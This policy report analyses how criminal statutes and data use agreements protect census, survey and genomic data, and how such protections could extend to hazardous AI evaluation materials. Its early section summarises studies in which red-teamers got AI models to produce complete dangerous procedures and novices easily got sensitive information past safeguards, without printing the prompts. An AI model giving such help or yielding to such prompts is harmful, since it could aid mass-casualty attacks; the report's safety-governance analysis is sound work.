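# Statutory penalties and data use agreements as protection for restricted research data and hazardous AI evaluation materials

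## Restricted data, hazardous evaluation materials and the ways they leak

Restricted research data are records that an organisation shares only with approved researchers, on stated terms, because open publication could harm someone. The organisation that holds the data and decides who may see them is the custodian, and a person or institution it admits is a recipient. In the United States, the legal footing of these arrangements, meaning the source of law that makes a disclosure punishable, varies. Criminal statutes protect some federal data, chiefly Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the Census Bureau, and the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA). For much other data, the only protection is a contract, usually called a data use agreement, and a recipient who breaks it risks losing access, reputation or a job. Some contracts fall in between, because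 a statute adds its own penalty for breaking them.

People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities now hold another kind of restricted material. Their test questions, answer keys, prompts, model outputs and protocols sometimes contain information that could help a reader cause serious harm. In this report, such items are called hazardous evaluation materials. No US statute covers them as a class, though several laws cover some of them. Evaluators who want outside experts to see these materials must give qualified people access while also giving them strong reasons to keep the contents confidential, a problem statistical agencies have worked on for decades.

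### Why custodians share at all

Census and survey records can still identify people after their names and addresses are deleted. The National Research Council, in *Expanding Access to Research Data* (2005), gave the example of household records without names but with codes for small geographic areas. Someone who knows that a family of eight lives in a certain village may be able to find their record and learn their income. But researchers want these geographic codes. One paper listed in the Census Bureau's *New Economic and Social Science Research Published in the CES Working Paper Series* studies food security in rural and urban places before and during the pandemic, which would be hard to do without some marker of place.

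The Census Bureau admits qualified researchers to secure facilities, the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, where they work with the detailed records. In *FSRDC Research Highlights*, the Bureau justifies this access by its benefits to public policy, science and the quality of the Bureau's own statistics. Outside researchers had begun or finished more than 600 projects on such data by April 2025, by the Bureau's count.

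A breach would hurt the custodian as well as the respondent, because people who distrust a census answer it less often. The National Research Council describes three suspicions about the census: that officials use it to find illegal immigrants, to track troublemakers or against respondents. In 2000, 74 percent of people who held all three suspicions mailed back their forms, compared with 86 percent of those who rejected all three. These are correlations, and in 1990 privacy attitudes explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in returns. But because a census counts the whole population, even a small shortfall means sending staff to many homes.

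UK Biobank, a larger and more exposed example from genomics, holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million volunteers in Britain. Rocher and Morley (2026) report in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* that more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used these records for over 18,000 publications. The collection is valuable because it is shared so widely. UK Biobank removes names, addresses and health-service numbers before sharing the records, but how far this protects participants is disputed. Rocher and Morley argue that individuals can often still be re-identified. Responding to press reports in March 2026, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, told participants that there was no evidence of any of them being unwillingly identified in 14 years of sharing. Both claims can be true, because attempted breaches are hard to detect and a clean record is therefore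 fairly weak evidence about the risk.

### What an AI safety evaluation produces

The evaluations at issue test whether an AI model could help someone do large-scale damage, such as by guiding work with a pathogen or an attack on a computer network. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists benchmarks, red-teaming exercises and uplift studies in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Each method produces different material.

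A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Two current sets on laboratory work with viruses and other human pathogens contain 107 and 100 text questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Such sets need not be hazardous, and the virology questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. Other evaluators have to include a hazard to test whether a model will detect it. For *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) wrote 46 tasks that resemble ordinary research but conceal a danger, typically in an attached data file, along with 61 legitimate tasks. They published two examples and restrict access to the full set of 107. In a cyberattack benchmark, the equivalent would be a flaw in real software together with a working way to exploit it. The answer key is often more sensitive than the questions because it contains the solutions.

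Red-teamers act as attackers and try to get a model to give dangerous help. They are left with the prompts that worked and the model's replies. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) put 480 red-teaming prompts to each of five AI systems and graded the 2,400 replies on a scale from refusal to a complete procedure. Complete procedures were rare, at 0.2 to 5.8 percent of replies depending on the system, but still came to about 57 documents. The grading was automatic, and nobody tested whether the procedures would work. The researchers nonetheless withhold the unredacted high-risk prompts and the complete high-severity replies from open release, and publish versions with placeholders for the agents and quantities.

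Uplift studies measure human performance, usually by comparing beginners who have an AI system with beginners who have only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones. The team collected chat logs, search histories and laboratory notebooks. Before publication, an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks and gave its authorisation. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends a protocol consistent with the study's explicit risk model, meaning its account of the harm the researchers fear. The more closely a trial follows that advice, the more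 its records will resemble notes from a real attempt to cause that harm, including where beginners get stuck.

An evaluation can be secret without being hazardous. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) introduces VirBench, a test set that its makers withhold so that AI developers do not accidentally train on the answers. A leak would spoil the test but would not teach anyone to do harm, so VirBench is not hazardous evaluation material as the term is used here.

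It is uncertain how much harm a leak of hazardous evaluation materials could do. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2 percent of novices with AI help completed the core sequence, against 6.6 percent without it, which suggests that written guidance falls some way short of what laboratory work requires. For tasks done at a computer, however, Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Nearly 90 percent of participants in that study also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. If people can already get such information from models, a leaked answer key adds less danger than its label implies. But Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025 and warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants also lost time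 because the models suggested wrong sequences and reagents, and an answer key checked by experts would not contain those errors.

Evaluators could avoid the risk by showing the material to nobody, but then outsiders would have to take their results on trust. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers in the field and found no independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of the main claim. This was a small pilot with a single coder, and the true rate could be as high as 28 percent within its margin of error. Developers also often test under time pressure, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that a wider pool of reviewers would improve the methods. Where full publication is too risky, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose that developers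 give the sensitive details to an independent third party, who vouches for them in the public report. All of this means giving hazardous material to people outside the organisation that made it, and there is little guidance on how to do so. Most policies assume that material is either public or private, as *BioTIER* (2026) notes.

### Who is harmed by a leak

Census records can endanger the people they describe. Hazardous evaluation materials usually don't describe anyone, but they can endanger third parties because of what people can learn from them. This is probably the difference between them that matters most legally.

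Before releasing a survey file, a custodian can remove the identifying details, which takes away much of the danger and leaves most of the research value. A hazardous test question is harder to make safe because the words that make it dangerous tend to be the ones that make it useful. Replacing them with placeholders makes the prompt safe to print but useless for running the test again.

It also changes what anyone can do after a leak. No custodian can recall a copied file of either kind, but a statistical agency knows whose records were in the file and can at least warn them. When a laboratory procedure leaks, there is no list of victims to warn, and a court order to delete the file does not erase what its readers have learned. Some evaluation materials do lose their danger with time, because developers can repair a model in a way that nobody can repair a pathogen. A prompt that defeats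 one model's safeguards is of little use once the developer has repaired them, so the Frontier Model Forum allows for wider sharing of such findings after a repair or a set period, for example 12 months.

### Six ways material gets out

Leaks differ in who causes them and why, and a threat that stops one sort of person may mean nothing to another.

- Careless exposure: a recipient leaves material where others can read it, without meaning to. Researchers who posted their computer code online sometimes posted UK Biobank data with it, in one case hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 participants, as Digital Health reported in *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026).
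- Knowing disclosure for gain or credit: someone with legitimate access passes material on for money, favour or reputation. In 1996, the National Research Council recounts, outsiders bribed ten Social Security employees to steal personal details, which then served to activate other people's credit cards.
- Access by deception: someone obtains the custodian's approval with a false account of who they are or what they want. An applicant might claim to be checking answer keys for a vaccine laboratory that has never heard of him.
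- Disclosure in the public interest: an insider releases material to expose a danger or a wrong. An evaluator's employee might give a newspaper unredacted model outputs to show that a developer had played down a risk.
- Theft by an outsider: someone with no access breaks in and takes a copy. An intruder might lift a question set from a university server.
- Republication by a downstream holder: someone who got the material from a recipient or a thief, and who has agreed to nothing, spreads it further. A blogger might find a leaked answer key on a forum and post it again.

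One incident can involve several of these routes, as when a careless upload leads to republication. Some routes have more documented cases than others. The closest case to disclosure in the public interest is only a complaint, in which a former chief data officer of the Social Security Administration alleged that the Department of Government Efficiency had put the data of more than 300 million Americans at risk, as Federal News Network reported in *‘Bedrock’ federal data sets are disappearing, as statistical agencies face upheaval* (2025).

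### Three questions and a case

The effect of a legal protection on any of these leaks depends on whom it binds, which acts it forbids, and who can impose what consequence. It may bind everybody, or only people who have signed, sworn or taken a job. It may forbid disclosure alone, or also careless storage, unauthorised use and lying to gain access. Depending on the protection, a prosecutor can seek prison, a court can award damages, or a custodian can close the account.

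UK Biobank's contract shows how the answers can differ from one leak to the next. In April 2026 UK Biobank discovered that participants' data were being offered for sale in China, which the chair of its Oversight Committee called a serious breach of its agreement with the research institutions involved (UK Biobank, 2026). Those institutions had signed the agreement, but a buyer would not have. In another case, UK Biobank itself suspended a major US university's access after one of the university's researchers handled the data carelessly.

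An invented case makes it easier to compare the legal protections for evaluation materials. A non-profit evaluator in the United States holds 200 hazardous test questions with answer keys, about twice the size of the pathogen sets mentioned above. It shares them with 40 people at 12 institutions, one of them abroad, so they can check the answers and run the questions on other models. The evaluator is the custodian, and the institutions and the people are recipients.

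Even if every recipient is careful, the chance of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each of the 40 has a one percent chance in a given year of letting the file out, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. If the chance per person is one in a thousand, it falls to about 4 percent. Both rates are assumptions, since very little is known about how often approved researchers leak files. Still, the difference between the results gives an evaluator good reason to want terms that make each recipient somewhat more careful. But such terms can only affect people the evaluator has dealt with. It can name all 40 recipients but not whoever reads the file after a leak, and it may find the institution abroad hard to reach through an American court.

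## Sworn researchers and designated agents under Title 13 and CIPSEA

Title 13 and CIPSEA let an agency show confidential records to outside researchers, who can be imprisoned for disclosing them. CIPSEA is broader because it covers data that federal agencies collect for statistical use under a pledge of confidentiality. Congress first passed CIPSEA in December 2002 and re-enacted it in January 2019, with a finding that people and businesses had varying degrees of legal protection when they answered government surveys.

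The criminal penalties in Title 13 and CIPSEA apply only to people who got the protected information through a position of trust, and nearly all of those people must first have sworn an oath. Anyone else who holds or repeats the information commits no crime under either statute. How far the penalties reach outsiders therefore depends largely on how outsiders come to hold such positions.

### What section 9 forbids

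Section 9 contains Title 13's rule of secrecy. In the U.S. Code's *Title 13—Census*, it places three prohibitions on the Secretary of Commerce, on the other officers and employees of the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, and on local census liaisons, whom local governments appoint to check the Bureau's address lists. These people may not:

- use the information for anything other than the statistical purposes for which the respondent supplied it;
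- publish anything from which a reader could identify the data of a particular person or establishment;
- let anyone except sworn officers and employees examine the individual reports.

A Bureau employee who looked up an address to help the police find someone would break the first rule, even if nobody published anything. The second rule covers tables as well as records. In a county with only one steel mill, a table of steel output by county reveals that mill's output without naming the mill. The third rule bars an unsworn visitor from looking at a report, even if she never repeats what she saw.

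The exceptions are few and specific. For example, respondents can ask for copies of their own answers, and the Bureau can share certain business data with two other federal statistical agencies, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Liaisons can see addresses in their own area and adjacent ones. The secrecy rules also don't cover information about governments that comes from public records.

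Since 1962 the section has also protected the copies that respondents keep. A company that keeps a copy of its census form doesn't have to give it to any other agency, and a court can't admit it as evidence without the company's consent.

### How an outsider becomes temporary staff

The third rule allows only sworn officers and employees to examine individual reports, which, read literally, would exclude every university researcher. However, section 23(c), which Congress added in 1976, lets the Secretary use temporary staff, including employees of other government bodies and of private organisations. These staff must assist the Bureau in work that Title 13 authorises and swear to observe section 9. The Bureau calls their position Special Sworn Status.

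Because of the first condition, a researcher enters as a helper to the Bureau rather than as a member of the public with a claim to the data. The Census Bureau's *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) states that nobody has a right to sworn status and that the Bureau grants it to further its own work. To approve a project, the Bureau must judge that the project can contribute to the success of its data programmes or improve them, so even an excellent social science study could be turned down.

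In January 1983 Congress gave the Secretary 180 days to publish the Bureau's policy on temporary staff, including the functions they could perform, the penalties they faced and the safeguards that would make them comply with section 9.

### One researcher from application to exit

Suppose a labour economist at a university wants to use the Census Bureau's records on individual firms to study what happens to workers after a factory closes. She starts at an online portal that serves all the federal statistical agencies. Under the Bureau's *Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), she selects every dataset she needs before she opens the application, and the Bureau encourages her to consult the administrator of a research data centre while she drafts it. The 2019 version of CIPSEA requires the agencies to use a common form, offer an appeals process and make each application and its outcome public.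 Approval should take 12 to 24 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025), and longer if a state government or another outside body must also agree.

According to the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, a researcher with an approved project must also undergo a background investigation, be fingerprinted and take an oath of confidentiality before she can enter the laboratory. She must have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years, which excludes many foreign scholars.

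On the Census Bureau's form *Special Sworn Status* (2012), the signer offers her services and then swears or affirms an affidavit of non-disclosure before an official legally authorized to administer oaths. The wording for regular employees, in the Bureau's *Oath of Non-Disclosure*, covers disclosure to any person "either during or after employment". The Bureau treats the duty as lifelong for both employees and sworn researchers.

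The researcher then takes training, which she must repeat every year, usually in October. The courses cover data stewardship, Title 13, the confidentiality of tax records and cybersecurity. She takes the tax course even if her project uses no tax data, because she might see some by accident in the laboratory. She cannot enter the laboratory without the current year's training.

Inside the research centre, a sworn researcher works at a terminal with no hard drive and no internet connection. Title 13 data stay on the Bureau's own servers, outside the centre. She may not bring a laptop or memory stick, or hold the door for a colleague who has forgotten his badge. She may keep her phone but may not call or text on it, and she can listen only to music she downloaded beforehand.

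Bureau staff also review every result for disclosure risk before she can use it elsewhere. Until they clear it, she may not take out even a handwritten note or tell an outside colleague whether an effect was positive or negative, although the Bureau has a quicker review for findings of that kind. Her status covers only the approved project and data. If she has a new idea partway through, she must ask the administrator whether it falls within the project's scope, and the Bureau will not release output outside that scope.

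A sworn researcher's duty of confidentiality continues after her project ends and she returns her badge. If she mentions a firm's payroll at a dinner thirty years later, and she knows the figure only from the census files, the law still applies to her.

These controls make it hard to tell how much protection the threat of prison adds, because the economist cannot remove the file whether or not she fears prosecution. But some researchers can now apply for remote access, where the Bureau has less control over who else sees the screen, so the oath presumably matters more there.

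The Atlanta research data centre (ARDC) warns in a fact sheet that researchers with Special Sworn Status are not employees or agents of the United States for purposes of liability. The government covers its employees' negligent acts in the course of their work, but sworn researchers are responsible for their own, even though they face the same criminal penalties as employees.

### What section 214 punishes

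Section 214 turns the duty of secrecy into a crime. For a sworn researcher, a prosecutor would have to show that:

- she is or was a staff member and had sworn to observe section 9;
- she published or communicated information;
- section 9 prohibits its disclosure;
- she obtained it through her work for the Bureau.

The last element matters because people can learn the same fact in other ways. If the economist reads a company's payroll in its annual report and repeats it, she commits no offence, even if the same number is in the census files. The words "being or having been" in the first element cover former staff and are the statutory basis for the lifelong duty.

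Section 214 took most of its present form in 1976. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the earlier version carried a maximum of two years in prison and a $1,000 fine. Congress raised these limits to five years and $5,000 and extended the offence to sworn staff. The same Act created section 23(c), so outsiders became liable to punishment at the same time as they gained access. Congress extended the offence to local liaisons in 1994, when it first let them see address lists.

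The 1976 Act also changed the test for a wrongful disclosure. Previously, it was a crime to disclose information without written authority from the Secretary or another authorised official, so a signed permission could make a disclosure lawful. Under the present wording, the test is whether section 9 prohibits the disclosure, and if it does, a superior's permission does not help the researcher.

Section 214 has gaps. It applies to someone who "publishes or communicates" information. A researcher who looked up her neighbour's income and told nobody would be using the data for a purpose that section 9 forbids, but section 214 as worded would not cover her. It is also doubtful that someone who leaves notes on a train has communicated anything. A stranger who finds the notes and posts them online has sworn no oath, so the section does not apply to him.

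Section 214 does not mention the offender's state of mind, but an honest mistake would probably not lead to a conviction, because American courts usually read some requirement of knowledge into a serious criminal statute that lacks one. The preceding section, on false statements by census employees, does require that the person act wilfully or knowingly. One could infer from this contrast that a disclosure is criminal under section 214 even if the person did not know it was wrong.

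### The size of the fine

Official sources give two different figures for the maximum fine. Section 214 sets it at $5,000, and the Census Bureau's *Title 13* page repeats that figure. The Bureau's *Federal Law*, a page for the public last revised on the same day in February 2025 as *Title 13*, gives a maximum of $250,000. The Bureau also gives its researchers the higher figure.

The likely explanation is a general law on criminal fines, section 3571 of Title 18. It sets a maximum fine of $250,000 for an individual convicted of a felony, which replaces a lower figure in an older statute unless that statute expressly exempts the offense. Section 214 contains no such exemption, and the offense is a felony because it carries up to five years in prison, so the Bureau's figure is probably correct. The Congressional Research Service says only that the general fines may apply. For a university researcher,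 the prison term and felony record would probably matter more than either fine.

### When the project uses tax data

Some records in a research data centre come from tax returns. Section 6103(j) of Title 26, the tax code, allows the Internal Revenue Service to share certain return information with the Census Bureau for the economic and population censuses and related statistical work. A researcher whose project uses these records must follow tax secrecy law as well as Title 13.

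The criminal penalties are largely the same. Section 7213(a)(1) of Title 26 also provides for up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine, with the same uncertainty about the higher general maximum. But tax law adds a civil remedy under section 7431, which allows a business whose tax information was disclosed without authorisation to seek damages without waiting for a prosecutor to act. Neither section 214 nor CIPSEA's criminal provision gives the injured party such a claim.

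### CIPSEA's conditions

Title 13 protects census information because of who collected it. CIPSEA, in sections 3561 to 3572 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code, protects information only if an agency acquired it under a pledge of confidentiality and for exclusively statistical purposes. Information that fails either condition is not covered, however private it is. For example, a benefits office that collects medical details to decide a claim is not collecting them for statistics, so CIPSEA does not cover its files, though other privacy laws may.

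The Act defines a statistical purpose as describing, estimating or analysing the characteristics of groups without identifying their members. The definition also covers developing the methods and systems for that work. Nonstatistical purposes include law enforcement, regulation and any other use that affects the rights or benefits of a particular respondent. It can therefore be unlawful to use a person's survey answer to evict them, even if the same answer was lawfully used to estimate average rents. A statistical agency must tell the public before collecting data for a nonstatistical purpose.

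The ban on disclosure covers data in identifiable form, meaning any form from which someone could reasonably infer the respondent's identity, directly or indirectly. Deleting names is not enough, as the example of the family of eight showed. The respondent can be a person or an organisation, but the definition assumes there is one, so it is hard to apply to AI test questions that describe nobody.

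An agency can disclose identifiable data for a nonstatistical use only if the respondent gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves and no other law forbids it. As a separate exception, the collecting agency may give a respondent's answers to law enforcement to prosecute the respondent for knowingly providing false statistical information, unless another federal law prohibits that.

### How an agency designates an agent

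Designated agents are CIPSEA's equivalent of the Bureau's temporary staff. A statistical agency can designate an agent by contract or special agreement, and the agent then becomes subject to the Act's limits and penalties. Congress gave this power only to statistical agencies and units, which the Director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget recognises as such because they mainly produce statistics.

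The definition covers several kinds of outsider, among them:

- university researchers and employees of private organisations, working temporarily under an official's control and supervision;
- people working under the authority of another government body;
- self-employed researchers, consultants and contractors;
- contractors who design or maintain the systems that hold the data.

An agent is always an individual, who must agree in writing to comply with all the laws that affect the agency's information. A university can sign a contract for its research team, but each person who works with the data must still become an agent. CIPSEA's definition of an agent explicitly mentions Special Sworn Status, so a sworn census researcher who meets the other conditions is also an agent.

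CIPSEA also lets the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Bureau of Labor Statistics share identifiable business data with one another under a written agreement that specifies the data, the purpose, the people who may examine the data and the security procedures. The receiving agency's staff and agents then face the same penalties for disclosure as the staff of the agency that first obtained the data.

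The 2019 version of the Act also requires agencies to expand access to their protected data where practicable, to rate the sensitivity of each dataset, and to consider whether they could produce a safer version for more people to use. Congress evidently expected more people to gain access.

### The offence in section 3572(f)

CIPSEA's criminal provision has more elements than section 214. The offender must be an officer, employee or agent of an agency that acquires information for exclusively statistical purposes. The offender must have taken the oath of office or sworn to observe the Act's limits, and must have obtained the information through that position. The offender must then wilfully disclose it to a person or agency not entitled to receive it, knowing that the Act prohibits disclosure of that specific information. The crime is a class E felony, the lowest federal grade, with a maximum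 of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

| | Title 13, section 214 | CIPSEA, section 3572(f) |
|---|---|---|
| Persons bound | Current and former Census Bureau employees and temporary staff who have sworn; local census liaisons | Officers, employees and agents of an agency that acquires data for exclusively statistical purposes, if they have sworn |
| Act | Publishing or communicating information whose disclosure section 9 prohibits | Disclosing protected information in any manner to a person or agency not entitled to it |
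| Mental element | None stated | Knowledge that the Act prohibits disclosure of the specific information, and wilful disclosure |
| Maximum penalty | Five years in prison; a fine of $5,000 on the section's own terms, or $250,000 by the Census Bureau's account | Five years in prison and a fine of $250,000 |
| Duration | Lifelong, because the section names former staff | No express words about former agents |

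The statutes differ most on whether the offender must know that the disclosure is prohibited. Suppose the economist means to email a table the Bureau has cleared to a co-author who has not sworn the oath, but attaches the wrong version, in which one cell reveals a single firm's revenue. Under CIPSEA she has a good defence, since she did not know she was sending prohibited information. Her defence under section 214 is weaker, because the section does not state a knowledge requirement and a court would have to read one into it.

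Annual training and signed undertakings make it harder for researchers to claim they did not know the rules. A researcher who has taken a confidentiality course every year for five years will have trouble persuading a jury of her ignorance, but she could still truthfully say she had made a mistake, such as misreading a table.

A person can meet the definition of an agent by agreeing in writing to obey the law, but the offence applies to someone who has taken the oath of office or sworn to observe the Act's limits. If an agency collects only signatures, a defendant could argue that he never swore to anything. The agency can avoid this problem by including a sworn statement in the agreement.

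How long the duty of confidentiality lasts is less certain under CIPSEA. Section 214 of Title 13 expressly covers people who used to work for the Bureau. Section 3572(f) of CIPSEA refers to someone who obtains information while "being" an officer, employee or agent and then discloses it. This could mean that the person only has to obtain the information during the appointment, or that they also have to disclose it during the appointment. The first reading fits the purpose of the Act better, since a pledge that ended with each agent's contract would give respondents little protection. But courts often resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Census researchers have less room for this argument because section 214 also applies to them.

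### Laws that also bind the government

Census respondents may worry more about their own government misusing their answers than about a researcher being careless with them. The National Research Council linked three suspicions to lower response rates in 2000, and all three were about what officials might do with the answers. Both statutes therefore restrict officials as well as outsiders. Section 9 of Title 13 applies first to the Secretary of Commerce. CIPSEA counts disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act as a nonstatistical purpose, so a newspaper cannot use a records request to obtain identifiable answers.

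Courts have enforced these limits against other parts of the government. In a 1958 case involving Bethlehem Steel, a federal court refused to order the Commerce Department to give census reports to the Justice Department or anyone else. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court held that sections 8 and 9 of Title 13 showed that Congress intended "to preclude all disclosure of raw census data" about individuals.

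But because these promises are statutory, Congress can withdraw them. In 1929, President Hoover proclaimed that nobody could be harmed by answering the census. From 1942 to 1947, the Second War Powers Act allowed the Secretary of Commerce to release census information for use in the conduct of the war. Margo Anderson and William Seltzer, who searched the surviving archives, reported in 2007 that the Bureau had given the Treasury Department names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area in 1943. The census law's criminal penalty did not protect those people, because Congress had already authorised the disclosure.

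Congress has also changed the law on how long census answers stay secret. In 1952 the Bureau and the National Archives agreed to keep the records closed for 72 years. The Justice Department advised in 1973 that a law on government records allowed the Archivist to open them after 50 years. In 1978 Congress gave the 72-year agreement the force of law.

Section 508 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, let senior Justice Department officials ask a judge, without the other side present, for an order to collect education records held by the Department of Education and use them in certain terrorism investigations and prosecutions. The section applied "notwithstanding" the confidentiality laws that would otherwise have prevented it. Congress repealed it in 2002 but enacted a similar power elsewhere in the U.S. Code. Education statistics have their own criminal penalty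 for disclosure, but section 508 shows that such a penalty does not keep data from the government once the law has been changed to allow access.

### The 2010 opinion on census confidentiality

It was less clear whether the PATRIOT Act had done the same to the census. Section 215 allowed the FBI to seek court orders for "any tangible things" relevant to certain terrorism and intelligence investigations, and census forms are tangible things. Before the 2010 census, the Commerce Department's general counsel asked whether the Secretary could be compelled to hand over census records.

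The Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the executive branch, concluded in *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010) that the PATRIOT Act does not override the confidentiality of census records. It relied on a presumption, which it traced back to 1944, that a general law about access to information does not override the specific protection of census records unless Congress makes that intention very clear. The office had taken the same approach in 1999 to a law on sharing people's immigration status with the immigration authorities.

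Section 215 did not mention the census, whereas section 508 of the same Act named the confidentiality laws it overrode, so Congress knew how to write an explicit override. Congress had also amended section 9 several times to add exceptions, but never one for section 215.

Within the Justice Department, the National Security Division argued that section 215 might permit an order against the Secretary, citing a clause in the PATRIOT Act that called for giving its provisions maximum effect. The Office of Legal Counsel replied that the clause applied only to provisions a court had held invalid or unenforceable. The FBI, which would have applied for the orders, agreed with the Commerce Department that census records were protected.

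The text favours the office's reading, mainly because of the comparison with section 508. But the opinion deals only with information that the Commerce Department holds and with direct requests to the Secretary. It does not cover surveillance, interception, or copies of census information held by third parties. The office was also interpreting existing statutes, and by its reasoning a new statute could open the records if it was explicit enough.

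CIPSEA is open to change in the same way. Under the 2019 Act, any law enacted after December 17, 2002 prevails over the Act's confidentiality rules to the extent that they conflict. Sometimes a later law has a smaller effect. The Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2015 provided for government cybersecurity screening of internet traffic, and in 2017 the Census Bureau revised its pledge to respondents to account for that screening.

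The Justice Department kept the 2010 opinion from the public for several years and released it only after abandoning a four-year court fight with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, according to KSL's *US legal opinion upheld privacy protections of census data*. Talking Points Memo's *Newly Released DOJ Email Prompts Questions About Census Confidentiality* reports that a lawsuit over plans to add a citizenship question to the census later revealed an internal department email that raised doubts about whether officials still stood by the opinion. Congress let section 215 lapse in 2020, but the same conflict with census confidentiality could arise under another broad law. Courts do not have to follow the opinion, and a later administration could withdraw it.

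## What a data use agreement can enforce by itself

Custodians of records outside Title 13 and CIPSEA, such as DNA data from research volunteers, often rely only on a data use agreement. In one well-documented American case, a federal agency took away a professor's access and his university dismissed him. The professor filed the lawsuit that followed.

The professor, Bryan Pesta, had agreed to an earlier version of the Data Use Certification, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) contract for genetic data in its restricted repositories. The current version applies to anyone with access since January 25, 2025. Social scientists sign a similar contract, the *Restricted Data Use Agreement* (2018), to get restricted files from the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), a data archive at the University of Michigan.

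### Who signs

The parties to the NIH certification are NIH, the principal investigator who leads the research, and the investigator's university or other home institution. The investigator must be a permanent employee with the standing of a tenure-track professor or senior scientist, so students and postdoctoral fellows cannot apply. An official with authority to bind the institution also signs the request. NIH therefore has commitments from both an investigator whose career could suffer from a violation and the investigator's employer.

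The investigator's students, employees and contractors get access without signing the request. They and the university's head of information technology become "approved users", and the investigator and the university must make sure that all approved users review and accept the terms. A collaborator at another university must submit a separate request through that university.

ICPSR also requires an investigator with a faculty post or similar rank and a signature from the university, but it adds a confidentiality pledge that each member of the research staff must sign. The signed pledge makes it hard for an assistant to claim later that they never agreed to confidentiality.

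### Limits on use and transfer

An applicant to NIH describes the planned research in one or two paragraphs, and the university certifies that the description is truthful. The team may use the data only for that project and must submit a new request to study a new question. Access lasts a year unless NIH renews it. NIH posts the description online with the investigator's name, so other scientists can compare the proposed research with what the investigator published.

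Approved users may not try to identify anyone in the data or produce images of participants' faces from it. They may not sell the data, or give it to anyone outside the approved request without NIH's written permission. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* applies this rule to chatbots, so a researcher who pastes restricted data into a public AI tool has broken the agreement. NIH also treats an AI model that an approved user develops from the data as a derivative of the data, so the user may not freely share the model either.

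One of the NIH terms rests on section 301(d) of the Public Health Service Act, which forbids approved users to disclose identifiable, sensitive information to people unconnected with the research and, in most circumstances, even to a court. But the section sets no fine or prison term, so NIH depends largely on the sanctions in its own agreement.

ICPSR limits its data to research and statistical uses and forbids users from linking a file to any other dataset without permission. It also gives them guidelines on which results they can publish. For example, a researcher should not publish a total if one case contributes more than 60 percent of it, because the total would roughly reveal that case's figure.

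Census Bureau staff check such results before they leave the research centre. Under ICPSR's agreement, researchers must apply the guidelines themselves, because ICPSR sends them the data by download or on a portable device. Most NIH repositories also allow downloads. ICPSR and these repositories give up physical control of the file and rely on the recipient's promise to protect it.

### Security, reporting and destruction

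Users of NIH data must follow the agency's security standards and report a breach within 24 hours of identifying it. They must submit a detailed written account three business days after that. ICPSR generally allows five business days for the first report. But according to its help page for universities, *My institution would like to modify the Restricted Data Use Agreement*, one of its archives requires notice within an hour, even of a suspected incident. The archive cannot negotiate this deadline because its contract with a federal office imposes it.

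When a project ends, NIH and ICPSR both want their data destroyed. NIH lets a university keep the minimum, encrypted, that others need to check the published results. ICPSR asks the investigator for a notarised affidavit of destruction. This deters false claims a little, because swearing a false affidavit can be a crime, but neither the affidavit nor NIH's document proves that no copy survives.

Custodians also depend heavily on recipients to report their own mistakes. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how NIH enforces its terms. GAO found that NIH does not proactively check whether researchers encrypt the data or lock up their servers, and looks into an institution's security only after it has reason to believe something has gone wrong. NIH officials said the volume of research made comprehensive reviews difficult. GAO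 replied that NIH could make better use of the annual reports it already collects, and that without more monitoring it may be missing violations.

### What a court could order

American courts usually remedy a broken contract by awarding the injured party money for its loss, which it must prove with reasonable certainty. If a university researcher posted an ICPSR file online and the archive spent $60,000 on technicians and on letters to the survey's sponsors, the archive could probably recover most of that. The greater harm may be that people refuse to answer the next survey, but a court could not easily estimate the cost of refusals that have not happened yet.

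People whose records are in the file did not sign the agreement, and outsiders can generally sue on a contract only if the parties intended to give them that right. ICPSR's *Policies on Terms of Use Violations* warns that a court may award damages to people harmed by a breach. However, neither ICPSR's 2018 agreement nor the NIH certification expressly gives survey respondents a right to sue.

A custodian could try to avoid having to prove its loss by agreeing on a sum in advance, known as liquidated damages. Courts enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to measure. They do not enforce a penalty, which is a sum out of proportion to the likely loss and meant to frighten the other side into compliance. A court might enforce a clause that set $50,000 for each leaked file, based on what earlier leaks had cost the archive. It almost certainly would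 not enforce one that set $10 million for any breach, including a late annual report. A contract therefore cannot reproduce the threat in section 214 of Title 13, even if the recipient is willing to sign it. NIH and ICPSR do not set a liquidated sum.

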